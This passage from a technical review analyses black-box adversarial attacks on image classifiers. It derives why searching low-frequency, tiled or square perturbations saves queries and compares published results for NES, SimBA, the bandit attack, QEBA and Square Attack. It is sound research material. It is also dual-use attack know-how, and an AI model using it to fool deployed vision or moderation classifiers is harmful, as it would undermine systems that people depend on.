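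The results of Bernhard and colleagues fit this account. They penalised models for giving different scores to an image and its low-pass version, which helped on SVHN but not on CIFAR-10. Even when they also low-pass filtered the CIFAR-10 images, accuracy under attack was at most 11%. They then penalised differences from both the low-pass and the high-pass version of each image. Although this second penalty does not favour low frequencies, the best models reached 36% on Small ImageNet and 12% on CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03.

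Bernhard and colleagues also improved adversarial training without adding a preference for low frequencies. Adversarial training alone gave their CIFAR-10 model 84% clean accuracy and 55% accuracy under attack. They then added a penalty on differences between the model's outputs for an image and for its high-pass version. This raised accuracy under attack to 60% and left clean accuracy unchanged, although the penalty gave no robustness by itself. They suggest that adversarial training already biases a network towards low frequencies, so a high-frequency constraint can complement it.

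Networks can also be made more robust with neural guidance, in which a network learns to classify images while one of its last layers learns to match recordings from a visual area of the human brain. Shao and colleagues studied ImageNet networks guided by seven such areas. Guidance by areas later in the visual pathway gave more robustness, and the more robust networks had more of their perturbation power below 3.5 cycles and between 28 and 56 cycles. People depend heavily on the 28 to 56 cycle band to recognise objects. The gain in robustness had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the share of power in that band and 0.87 with the share below 3.5 cycles.

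Such correlations cannot identify a cause, because anything that changes steadily from one brain area to the next would correlate with robustness. Shao and colleagues therefore imposed the frequency preferences directly. They scrambled the phases outside a chosen band in 30% or 50% of the training images, which destroys the shapes outside that band but keeps the power. The perturbation spectra confirmed that the networks came to favour the intended bands.

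Favouring 28 to 56 cycles made the networks less robust than the baseline, and a stronger preference reduced robustness further. Favouring both bands also reduced robustness. Networks steered towards low frequencies were as robust as the baseline or slightly more so, although their spectra had moved much further than those of the guided networks. If the low-frequency shift were the main cause of the guided networks' robustness, this larger shift should have produced at least as large a gain.

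Shao and colleagues conclude that the shift mostly accompanies robustness. They argue that a network given a frequency preference learns which part of the spectrum to use, while one trained with guidance also learns which information to extract there. The experiment is limited because scrambling changes the training images while guidance changes the network's internal representation, so the two may produce similar spectra in different ways. Low frequencies seem to carry some of the robust information, since scrambling only the frequencies below 3.5 cycles reduced robustness more than scrambling only those from 28 to 56 cycles.

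## Why does searching only low frequencies save queries?

A black-box attacker has to use queries to find which changes raise the loss, and learns only a little about the gradient from each one. Searching only low frequencies saves queries if the low band's share of the gradient energy is larger than its share of the coefficients. Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet classifiers with 224×224 images, where this is the case. The measured savings are mostly two- to five-fold, much less than a simple calculation predicts.

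### How much of the gradient a few queries reveal

Suppose the attacker sees scores and can compute the loss at any image. Nudging the image a small distance along a direction $u$ of length 1 changes the loss in proportion to $g\cdot u$, the component of the input gradient $g$ along $u$. After trying $q$ directions at right angles to each other, the attacker knows $q$ components of the gradient and nothing about the rest. The natural estimate adds up the known components:

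$$\hat g=\sum_{i=1}^{q}(g\cdot u_i)\,u_i$$

This is the projection of $g$ onto the span of the tested directions. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses the fact that no other combination of those directions comes closer to the true gradient.

The squared cosine between $\hat g$ and $g$ measures the accuracy of the estimate. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

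$$\cos^2(\hat g,g)=\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{(g\cdot u_i)^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

If the attacker tried all $d$ directions, the terms would add up to 1. The directions are random, so each term has the same expected value, $1/d$, and the expected squared cosine after $q$ directions is

$$\mathbb E[\cos^2]=\frac{q}{d}$$

An ImageNet image has $d=150{,}528$ values, so 100 directions give a squared cosine of 0.00066, or a cosine of about 0.026.

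Attackers usually draw their directions independently, so the directions overlap slightly. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) derives the error of such estimates for any way of drawing the directions. When all directions are equally likely, the formula gives $q/(d+q-1)$ instead of $q/d$, which is almost the same when $q$ is much smaller than $d$.

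An attacker can often succeed with a poor estimate of the gradient. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) gave a random 20% of the pixel values the correct gradient sign and the others a random sign. The resulting sign pattern has a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 with the true one, yet a single step of 0.05 per pixel value along these signs fooled an ImageNet classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 images.

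They also prove that the standard score-based method, natural evolution strategies (NES), is nearly as accurate as least-squares estimation, which is optimal if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. NES, described in the opening section, nudges all pixel values at once along random directions. To use fewer queries, an attacker must know something about the gradient in advance, for example that much of its energy lies at low frequencies.

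### Drawing directions from a subspace

Let $S$ be a subspace with $k$ dimensions, such as the lowest DCT coefficients, and let $a$ be the share of the gradient energy in $S$. Directions drawn from $S$ reveal only the part of the gradient that lies there. This part has squared length $a\|g\|^2$, and on average each of the $k$ directions that span $S$ captures $a\|g\|^2/k$ of it. For up to $k$ directions at right angles, the expected squared cosine is therefore

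$$\mathbb E[\cos^2]=\frac{aq}{k}$$

To reach the same accuracy in the full space, the attacker needs more directions by a factor of

$$\frac{ad}{k}$$

The saving factor is the subspace's share of the energy, $a$, divided by its share of the dimensions, $k/d$. A random subspace holds on average a share $k/d$ of the energy, so the factor is 1 and the attacker saves no queries. This agrees with *Subspace Attack* (2019), in which the failure rate and the number of queries barely changed with the size of a random subspace once it had more than 500 dimensions. Reducing the number of dimensions is therefore not enough by itself. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma, Ding and Brubaker in which perturbing only high frequencies did not bring the same benefit as perturbing low ones.

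The subspace also limits the accuracy of the gradient estimate. After querying $k$ directions, the attacker knows the gradient's full component in $S$, and the squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is $a$. More queries can't raise it, because the rest of the gradient lies outside $S$.

A similar formula holds for attackers who see only labels. They can place the image on the decision boundary, nudge it in random directions and record on which side it lands. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, prove that for $B$ such queries in a subspace with $n$ dimensions, and very small nudges, the expected cosine is

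$$c_n\,\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the gradient's length that lies in the subspace, so $\rho^2=a$. The constant $c_n$ is between 0.64 and 1, and about 0.8 in high dimensions. Apart from the constant, the square of this expression is $aq/k$ again. A label at the boundary is thus worth about 64% as much as an exact measurement of the loss, but the attacker also needs queries to find the boundary and return to it after every step.

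Li and colleagues report $\rho=0.5$ on ImageNet for a subspace with 1/16 of the dimensions, so $a=0.25$ and the predicted saving is a factor of 4. With 100 queries, the formula gives a cosine of about 0.02 in the full space and 0.04 in the subspace. They report about 0.06 for the subspace, but their theorem allows at most 0.052 for these values.

### Predicting the saving from a white-box attack

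The white-box attacks of Guo and colleagues on ImageNet give a second estimate of $a$. By the margin formula for linear classifiers, as calculated earlier, the low band at $r=1/8$ holds about 40% of the gradient energy. The predicted saving is then

$$\frac{ad}{k}\approx0.40\times\frac{150{,}528}{2{,}352}\approx 26$$

The 26-fold saving is an inference from their table. Guo and colleagues don't publish it, and it holds only if the loss is close to linear over the distance that the perturbation covers. The same calculation for the other ratios gives:

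| Frequency ratio | Share of energy, $a$ | Predicted saving, $ad/k$ | Length of best perturbation, relative to full space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.40 | 26 | 1.6 |
| 1/16 | 0.17 | 44 | 2.4 |
| 1/32 | 0.18 | 182 | 2.4 |

The last row can't be right for a typical image, because the block at $r=1/32$ lies inside the block at $r=1/16$ and so can't contain more energy. The average perturbation is probably taken over only the images on which the attack succeeded, and at $r=1/32$ these were the easiest 56%.

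A black-box attacker who is allowed a large perturbation does not need an accurate gradient. Guo and colleagues allow a mean squared change of 0.001, so the perturbation can be six times as long as the average white-box one. In a linear model, a perturbation of that length reaches the decision boundary if its direction has a cosine of 1/6 with the gradient. To find such a direction (squared cosine 0.028), the attacker has to search about 4,200 directions in the full space, but only about 160 in the low-frequency band at $r=1/8$.

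### What the attacks saved in practice

Guo and colleagues modified the boundary attack, which uses only the classifier's predicted label. The attack starts from a noise image that the classifier mislabels and moves it towards the original photograph. In each step, it adds random noise, returns the image to its previous distance from the photograph and then moves it slightly closer. It keeps the new image only if the classifier still mislabels it. The modified version draws the random noise from the low-frequency DCT coefficients.

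They made the same change to NES, with random target classes, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03 and $r=1/2$ for all images. Both attacks ran against ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet:

| Attack and measure | Queries, full space | Queries, low frequencies | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack, median to reach a mean squared change of 0.001 | 4,020 | 1,128 | 3.6-fold |
| Boundary attack, average to reach an $\ell_2$ norm of 6.98 | 14,217 | 2,926 | 4.9-fold |
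| NES, median | 22,389 | 12,444 | 1.8-fold |
| NES, average | 31,879 | 17,558 | 1.8-fold |

The NES medians include only successful runs. The success rate rose from 94.7% to 98.6%, so the query savings did not come from more failures on difficult images.

Part of the boundary attack's gain comes from a change other than the frequency restriction. The original attack sends two queries per step, one after adding the noise and one after moving closer. For the low-frequency version, Guo and colleagues fixed the noise step at a large size, which made the first query unnecessary. The median number of steps fell 1.8-fold, from about 2,010 to 1,128. They don't report a full-space attack with the same change, so we can't tell how much of the 3.6-fold saving in queries comes from the frequency restriction. It might be more than 1.8-fold if the large fixed step works only with smooth noise.

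For NES, the formula allows at most a 4-fold saving, because the block at $r=1/2$ holds a quarter of the coefficients and $a$ can't exceed 1. The real limit is lower because some of the energy lies outside that block. For example, if 40% of the energy lies in the block at $r=1/8$ and the other 60% is spread evenly over the remaining coefficients, the block at $r=1/2$ holds about 54% of the energy. The predicted saving is then 2.2-fold, not far from the measured 1.8.

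The formula also compares only the queries needed for one equally accurate gradient estimate, whereas an attack takes many steps. If each step has a fixed length and uses a fixed number of queries, the loss rises in proportion to the cosine at each step. Restricting the search multiplies the cosine by $\sqrt{ad/k}$, so the number of steps falls only by that factor. The predicted 26-fold saving at $r=1/8$ shrinks to about 5-fold, and the 2.2-fold saving for NES to 1.5-fold.

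An attacker with a tight limit on perturbation length should get closer to the full factor. Inaccurate steps also move the image sideways, which uses up the allowed length, so the sum of all steps has to point close to the gradient. The accuracy of that sum depends on the total number of queries, as long as the gradient changes little along the way. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry found that successive gradients in their NES attacks typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, which suggests that the gradient does change little.

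In Li and colleagues' experiments, the saving was closer to the square root of $ad/k$. They attacked a ResNet-18 on 50 pairs of ImageNet images, using 100 queries per gradient estimate, and compared low-frequency directions at a ratio of 1/4 with HopSkipJump, a label-only attack that draws directions from the full space. With the mean squared change limited to 0.001, the low-frequency attack succeeded on 42% of the pairs after 5,000 queries and 76% after 10,000. HopSkipJump reached 50% after 10,000 and 84% after 20,000, so the saving was slightly less than two-fold. For their subspace, $ad/k=4$, so the square root is 2.

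The boundary attack saved less than even the square root predicts. The estimate of 4,200 directions in the full space happens to be close to the measured 4,020 queries, but the low-frequency attack needed about seven times as many queries as the 160 directions estimated for it. One likely reason is that the boundary attack doesn't estimate a gradient. It discards every rejected step, although a rejection also contains information about the boundary. Each accepted step also moves the image only a little closer to the photograph (1% at the start, adjusted later), so even a perfect choice of directions would take many steps. Finally, the value $a=0.40$ comes from short white-box perturbations, and the boundary attack is far from the photograph for much of its run, where the gradient may have a different spectrum.

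### Why the band can't be too narrow

A narrower band usually has more gradient energy per coefficient, so the first queries reveal more. But it also lowers the maximum accuracy of the gradient estimate, and the shortest successful perturbation inside it is longer. At $r=1/32$, the block contains 147 coefficients, with frequencies up to 3 cycles along each side. Yin and colleagues' heat maps show that ImageNet classifiers withstand noise at the very lowest frequencies, so it's not surprising that even a white-box attacker often failed in this block.

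The best width also depends on how many queries the attacker can afford. The table uses the values of $a$ inferred from the white-box attacks and the version of the formula for independent directions, $aq/(k+q-1)$. It shows the expected squared cosine:

| Directions tried | Full space | $r=1/8$ | $r=1/16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0007 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
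| 100,000 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

The narrowest band is best up to about 750 directions. After that, $r=1/8$ is better, and the full space overtakes it only at about 97,000 directions.

Images also differ in how their gradient energy is spread over the spectrum and how far they are from the decision boundary. For an image close to the boundary, a narrow band can be enough, since a perturbation 2.4 times as long as necessary may still fit the budget. For an image far from the boundary, a short enough perturbation may exist only in a wider band.

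Guo and colleagues therefore let the boundary attack choose $r$ separately for each image. They use a method called Hyperband, which starts several runs at each of the ratios 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 and stops the less successful half every 500 steps until one ratio remains. Choosing the ratio also takes queries, and it isn't clear whether the median of 1,128 includes the stopped runs. If it does, the attack succeeded on the typical image after fewer than 300 steps in each run, even with a single run per ratio.

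One of their results contradicts the simple account. When they fixed $r$ for all images, the wider bands made faster progress in the first 2,500 steps and then stalled, while the narrower ones were slower at first but eventually reached small perturbations. The formula predicts the reverse. This may be because almost any direction works while the image is still far from the photograph, so the density of useful directions matters only later, when the attack rejects most of its steps. The starting image also contains noise at all frequencies, so the final perturbation, unlike a white-box one, is not limited to the chosen band.

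NES was not very sensitive to $r$, and Guo and colleagues used one value for every image. The $\ell_\infty$ budget may reduce the differences between values of $r$, because clipping each pixel value to the budget adds other frequencies to the perturbation.

### How recent attacks use frequency

Some recent attacks reuse the low-frequency subspace with little change. *GSBA$^K$* (2025), a score-based attack, draws its noise from the lowest quarter of the DCT frequencies along each side. This leaves 9,408 of the 150,528 dimensions, the same number as in Li and colleagues' experiments. All its tests use this value because earlier papers did. *AdvSplat* (2026) adjusts only the lowest DCT coefficients in each block of an image, but it attacks a model that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also tries to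 avoid the high-frequency artefacts of attacks on single pixels, but it works in the compressed representation of a generative model instead of a frequency band.

Published savings are not always easy to reproduce. SimBA-DCT, a later attack by Guo and colleagues, changes one DCT coefficient at a time and keeps the changes that help. Its published results for one ImageNet network show success on 97.8% of images with an average of 1,283 queries. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) reports a rerun that succeeded on 86.9% with 2,112 queries and larger perturbations.

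Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, use frequency only to choose a starting direction for a label-only attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget. They cut the photograph into blocks, take the DCT of each and measure how much each coefficient varies from block to block. They then draw random coefficients with the same variances, transform them back into pixels and keep only the signs. This uses no queries and gives a blotchy pattern that is strongest at the frequencies where the photograph varies most.

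The search starts at low frequencies because ImageNet models were most sensitive to noise at low block frequencies, and sensitivity generally fell towards the high ones. However, sensitivity matches image variance more closely in some channels than in others. For a ResNet-50, the correlation was above 0.9 in the two colour channels but only 0.03 in the brightness channel, which affects the models most.

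The new direction still works well as a starting point. On a ResNet-50, the attack had to change each pixel value by 0.078 on average before the label changed, compared with 0.36 for Gaussian noise. With at most 50 queries and a budget of 0.05, the complete attack succeeded on 55% of images, compared with 22.5% for ADBA, the best earlier attack. Both reached 100% at 5,000 queries. The frequency start therefore helps most when an attacker can make very few queries.

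The same paper also contains a clear case of no gain. ADBA starts from a uniform change, in which every pixel value moves by the same amount, and improves it by flipping the signs in ever smaller groups of pixels. Liu and colleagues combined this search with different starting directions and allowed 500 queries for each of 200 images:

| Starting direction | Vision transformer | Adversarially trained Wide ResNet-50 |
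|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 52.5% | 16.5% |
| Uniform change | 75.5% | 45.0% |
| Frequency-based | 75.5% | 28.5% |

The frequency-based start did no better than the uniform change on the transformer and much worse on the robust network. A uniform change is a pattern at zero frequency, so this doesn't show that low frequencies are useless. Gaussian noise, which spreads over the whole spectrum, did worst on both networks.

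The frequency-based start beat the uniform one only when paired with a new search that preserves the pattern by flipping each patch of equal signs as a whole. With that search, the frequency-based start succeeded 85.5% of the time on the transformer, against 75.5% for the uniform start. On the robust network, the rates were 47.0% and 45.0%, a difference within sampling error.

The best block size also varied by model, from 16 pixels for the robust Wide ResNet-50 to 4 for the transformer and 2 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues tried targeting the frequencies a particular model is most sensitive to, but this helped only slightly with the right model and did much worse with the wrong one. They also tested starting directions made of alternating blocks and of random coloured squares, without the DCT. The ResNet-50's label changed at an average of 0.108 per pixel value for the blocks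 and 0.091 for the squares, so these simple shapes gave most of the advantage of the frequency-based start.

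## How do tiles, squares and upsampled noise use the same idea?

An attacker can search for smooth perturbations without computing a DCT. They can tile the perturbation, giving all pixels in a square block the same value, or draw a small noise image and enlarge it. Both methods leave fewer values to choose. Like a low-frequency band, they save queries only if the smaller space holds a larger share of the gradient energy than of the dimensions. Several well-known attacks use smooth perturbations, but most of them also change the search in other ways, so their query counts don't isolate the effect of smoothness.

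### Neighbouring pixels have similar gradients

Nearby pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues found that the gradients at nearby pixels tend to be similar too. They took the input gradients of 5,000 random ImageNet images, cut each into blocks of $k\times k$ pixels and replaced every value with the average of its block in the same colour channel. They report that the cosine similarity between the averaged and original gradients stayed relatively high even for large blocks.

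Block averaging is a projection onto the images that are constant within each block, so the squared cosine is the share $a$ of the gradient energy that lies in those images. These images span $1/k^2$ of the dimensions. By the formula from the previous section, tiling reduces the queries needed for an equally accurate gradient estimate by a factor of $k^2$ times the squared cosine. With 6-pixel blocks, tiling saves queries when the cosine exceeds 1/6. A cosine of 0.3 reduces the queries by a factor of 3.2, and a cosine of 0.5 by a factor of 9.

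They also checked whether a few components hold most of the gradient's length, which would let an attacker recover the gradient from few measurements. On Inception v3, this was not the case for pixels, wavelets or a set of directions fitted to the gradients themselves. Tiling can still work when the energy is spread over thousands of components, as long as the smooth ones hold a disproportionate share.

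### A block as a low-pass filter

Averaging $k$ neighbouring pixels in a row of $N$ multiplies the amplitude of a wave with $f$ cycles by

$$H(f)=\left|\frac{\sin(\pi k f/N)}{k\,\sin(\pi f/N)}\right|$$

Ilyas and colleagues used 6-pixel tiles, and Inception v3 takes images 299 pixels wide. For these values the formula gives:

| Cycles per image | Amplitude left after averaging |
|---|---|
| 10 | 94% |
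| 25 | 64% |
| 50 | 0% |
| 75 | 24% |
| 100 | 0% |
| 125 | 17% |

At 50 cycles, one block covers a full cycle, so the light and dark halves cancel. At 75 cycles it covers one and a half, and the extra half doesn't cancel. About 50 blocks fit along each side, and a grid of 50 values can hold at most 25 cycles. An ideal low-pass filter with the same number of dimensions would therefore keep everything up to 25 cycles and nothing above. The block instead weakens waves below 25 cycles and lets through some above it.

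A tiled perturbation also contains high frequencies, because its value jumps at the edges of the blocks. If every block gets an independent random value, the average power at each frequency is proportional to $H(f)^2$, and about 60% of the pattern's squared length lies at or below 25 cycles in both directions. Bilinear interpolation, which enlarges a small image by blending between neighbouring values, smooths the jumps and raises that share to about 90%. The remaining high frequencies may still help an attacker, since ImageNet classifiers are also sensitive to noise above 25 cycles.

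### The bandit attack

Ilyas and colleagues built tiling into an attack named after bandit optimisation, in which one chooses repeatedly and learns only the result of each choice. The attack keeps a hidden vector $v$, its current guess at the gradient. With 6-pixel tiles on Inception v3, $v$ has about 7,500 values instead of 268,203. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the attack starts with $v=0$ and repeats these steps:

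1. Draw a random vector $u$ of the same size as $v$.
2. Enlarge $v+\delta u$ and $v-\delta u$ to the full image size, and query the loss after nudging the image $x$ a small amount $\tau$ along each.
3. Update the hidden vector, with $\eta$ as the step size:

$$v\leftarrow v+\eta\,\frac{L(x+\tau(v+\delta u))-L(x+\tau(v-\delta u))}{\delta\tau}\,u$$

4. Move the image a fixed distance along the enlarged $v$, and pull it back inside the budget if necessary.

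If adding $u$ raises the loss more than subtracting it does, $v$ moves towards $u$. Otherwise, $v$ moves away from it. (The published pseudocode subtracts the two losses in the opposite order, which would turn $v$ away from the gradient.) Two queries give very little information about the gradient, but $v$ accumulates information from successive pairs. This works because the gradient changes slowly as the image moves. The $\ell_2$ version of NES in the same tests uses 10 queries per step and then discards the estimate.

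Ilyas and colleagues tested the attack with and without tiling on 10,000 ImageNet images, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The query counts below are averages over the images that NES also solved, on Inception v3:

| Attack | $\ell_2$ queries | $\ell_2$ failures | $\ell_\infty$ queries | $\ell_\infty$ failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 2,938 | 34.4% | 1,735 | 22.2% |
| Bandit attack, memory only | 2,421 | 30.4% | 1,214 | 11.6% |
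| Bandit attack, memory and tiling | 999 | 15.5% | 703 | 4.6% |

Under the $\ell_2$ budget, memory of past gradients saved a factor of 1.2, and adding tiling saved a further factor of 2.4. Under the $\ell_\infty$ budget, the factors were 1.4 and 1.7. No version used tiling without memory, so the table shows the gain from tiling only when memory is already present.

The 2.4-fold saving is far below the 36-fold reduction in dimensions. If queries fall by a factor of $ak^2$, the saving implies that tiled images hold about 7% of the gradient energy, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.26. If queries fall only by the square root of that factor, the share is about 16% and the cosine is 0.4.

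On VGG16 under the $\ell_2$ budget, the attack with tiling averaged fewer queries than NES (594 versus 1,244) but failed on more images (17.2% versus 11.6%). A bug may explain some of the failures. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) found in *Square Attack* that the code chose which images to attack without first rescaling the pixel values as the networks expected. After they fixed it, the $\ell_2$ failure rate fell to 10.2% on VGG16 and from 15.5% to 9.8% on Inception v3. They did not rerun the other two attacks in the table. If the bug affected all three, the ratios between the rows are more trustworthy than the absolute numbers.

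### Enlarged noise

*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) searches over a small array $z$ and adds the enlarged version $D(z)$ to the image. $D$ is either bilinear interpolation or the second half of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. The attacker trains the autoencoder beforehand on unlabelled images, which uses no queries. The autoencoder's output can contain edges and textures typical of photographs, so it need not be smooth.

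AutoZOOM estimates the gradient from a single random direction per step (two queries) until it finds an adversarial image. It then averages over more directions to make the perturbation smaller. Tu and colleagues tested it with random target classes on 50 ImageNet images and Inception v3. The array $z$ had 1.15% of the image's dimensions, or about 32×32 values per channel. Their baseline was ZOO, an older attack that estimates the gradient one coordinate at a time, with 256 queries per step. ZOO succeeded on 76% of images with an average of 2.2 million queries. AutoZOOM succeeded on all of them, with an average of 14,229 queries using interpolation and 13,525 using the autoencoder.

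This 99% reduction is almost no evidence about smoothness, because ZOO used the same bilinear enlargement from the same number of dimensions. The reduction came mostly from replacing coordinates with random directions. In a separate test in the full image space, AutoZOOM did not succeed on ImageNet within 200,000 queries. Tu and colleagues report that the smaller space reduced queries by 95% or more on ImageNet and by 35% to 40% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. These figures are for the autoencoder, so they include the effect of whatever it learned about images besides smoothness. The autoencoder was only 5% better than interpolation on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10, in the setting with the fewest queries, it needed 259 queries compared with 624 for interpolation.

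QEBA, a label-only attack by Li and colleagues, uses the same idea. It can draw its random directions from any of three subspaces. One is the low-frequency DCT band described in the previous section, and another consists of small noise images enlarged by bilinear interpolation. The paper's theorem about the accuracy of gradient estimates assumes that the basis patterns are at right angles. Neighbouring interpolated patterns overlap, so the theorem applies only approximately to the interpolated subspace.

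For the remaining subspace, the attacker computes gradients on reference models and takes the principal components, the directions in which those gradients vary most. If a gradient pattern is equally likely to appear anywhere in an image, these components are close to Fourier waves ranked by gradient energy, so the attacker measures which frequencies matter instead of assuming that the low ones do. The reference models don't have to share the target's training data, but the attacker needs full access to them.

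Li and colleagues report that on ImageNet and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, all three versions reached smaller perturbations with fewer queries than the full-space attack HopSkipJump. They do not name a best version, and they conjecture that the ranking depends on the size of the dataset, the smoothness of the model and the goal of the attack.

### One direction at a time

SimBA, the attack in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019), allows a cleaner comparison because two versions of it differ only in the directions they use. SimBA picks a random direction from a fixed set of orthogonal directions and adds a step of length 0.2. If the probability of the correct class falls, it keeps the step. Otherwise it tries the opposite step, and if that fails too, it discards the direction. Because the directions are orthogonal and SimBA never reuses one,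 the perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm after $T$ steps is at most $0.2\sqrt T$.

The pixel version of SimBA changes one colour value of one pixel at a time. SimBA-DCT changes DCT coefficients instead, starting with the lowest eighth of the frequencies along each side and adding higher ones once those run out. On a sample ImageNet image and a ResNet-50, 98% of the low-frequency directions lowered the probability of the correct class when added or subtracted, compared with 73% of the pixel directions. The low-frequency directions also lowered it faster.

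| Test | Measure | Pixels | Low-frequency DCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, untargeted | Average queries | 1,665 | 1,283 |
| | Median queries | 944 | 582 |
| | Average $\ell_2$ norm | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Average queries | 7,899 | 8,824 |
| | Median queries | 7,038 | 4,854 |
| | Average $\ell_2$ norm | 9.53 | 7.04 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Average queries | 322 | 353 |
| | Median queries | 297 | 312 |
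| | Average $\ell_2$ norm | 2.04 | 2.21 |

On ImageNet, searching low frequencies cut the number of queries by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 in the untargeted test and produced smaller perturbations. In the targeted test, the median number of queries fell but the average rose, because a minority of images were hard to attack at low frequencies. The success rate also fell from 100% to 96.5%. On CIFAR-10, low frequencies brought no gain. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the small image size, but CIFAR-10 classifiers are also sensitive to the highest frequencies in their images, so a low-frequency search has less of an advantage.

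### Random squares

Square Attack doesn't estimate a gradient either. Its $\ell_\infty$ version starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which changes each colour channel by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random. At each step it picks a square at a random position, not on a fixed grid like the tiles, and sets the change throughout the square to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, with one random sign per colour channel. It then queries the model once and keeps the new square if the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score shrinks. On a 224-pixel image, the squares are 50 pixels wide at first and shrink to 3 pixels over 10,000 queries.

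Andriushchenko and colleagues justify the squares with an argument about convolution. Suppose an attacker may change only a certain number of pixels, each by at most $\varepsilon$. A convolutional filter's output can change by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the filter's absolute weights, and it can reach that maximum only where the whole filter fits inside the changed region. A square has room for more filter positions than any other shape with the same area. With 36 pixels and a 3×3 filter, a 6×6 square has room for 16 positions, a 4×9 rectangle for 14 and a 2×18 strip for none.

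The argument explains why the changed pixels should be close together, but not why they should all change in the same direction. A filter's response is largest when the signs of the change match those of its weights, and a filter that subtracts neighbouring pixels from each other doesn't respond to a uniform change except at the square's edges. Using a single sign makes sense if the gradient is smooth. If the gradient is constant over a square $h$ pixels wide, a change with one sign alters the loss about $h$ times as much as a change with a random sign at each pixel.

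Using a common sign also has a drawback, because a gradient that alternates in sign from pixel to pixel cancels inside every 2×2 square, as the frequency response of a block predicts. For this reason, their convergence proof covers only squares with independent signs.

They also measured how much each design choice contributes. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. All versions succeeded on every image.

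| Pixels changed per step | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Independent | Random noise | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered | Independent | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
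| Square | One per channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Gathering the changed pixels into a square reduced the average number of queries from 401 to 153, even though a square with independent signs is as rough as pixel noise. Making the square smooth by giving its pixels a common sign reduced the average further to 73. The compact shape therefore contributed at least as much as the smoothness.

The stripes also helped, although they are not a low-frequency pattern. They are constant from top to bottom but vary randomly between columns, so on average only an eighth of their squared length lies below 14 cycles. On VGG16 the median successful attack took one query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the successfully attacked images.

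The attack also worked on networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters skip pixels. On three such networks, it needed an average of 48 to 86 queries, so its success does not depend on filters that cover adjacent pixels.

### Which query counts can one compare?

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the bandit attack, SimBA-DCT and their own attack on ResNet-50, with the same budgets and limit of 10,000 queries. They used 1,000 ImageNet images and no target class. The query counts cover only successful attacks.

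| Attack | Budget | Failures | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit attack | $\ell_\infty$, 0.05 | 1.4% | 727 | 136 |
| Square Attack | $\ell_\infty$, 0.05 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| Bandit attack | $\ell_2$, 5 | 6.8% | 939 | 392 |
| SimBA-DCT | $\ell_2$, 5 | 12.7% | 582 | 467 |
| Square Attack | $\ell_2$, 5 | 0.7% | 616 | 170 |

Better-placed smooth patterns do not fully explain the ten-fold gap under the $\ell_\infty$ budget. The version of Square Attack with scattered pixels, independent signs and a noise start has no smoothness, yet it averaged 393 queries with a median of 132. The bandit attack, which uses tiling, averaged 727 with a median of 136. A simple random search that always changes every pixel by the full budget thus did at least as well as a gradient estimate that exploits smoothness.

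The best small $\ell_\infty$ perturbation changes every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$. A cosine wave that peaks at $\varepsilon$ changes pixels by only about $0.64\varepsilon$ on average. Blocks of $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ change every pixel by $\varepsilon$ and are still fairly smooth, so they suit an $\ell_\infty$ budget better than DCT waves do.

Under an $\ell_2$ budget, Square Attack also keeps the perturbation at its maximum length, by moving length from one square window to another. SimBA-DCT builds its perturbation up from zero and cannot undo a step. Once the perturbation reaches the limit, the attack makes no more progress, which explains its higher failure rate. On the images that all three attacks solved, SimBA-DCT averaged 563 queries and Square Attack 287. SimBA-DCT's reported average of 582 queries is lower than Square Attack's 616 only because it leaves out the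 images on which SimBA-DCT failed.

The ranking changes in targeted attacks. On Inception v3 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5 and a limit of 60,000 queries, Square Attack failed on 33.5% of images, SimBA-DCT on 25.5% and the bandit attack on 24.5%.

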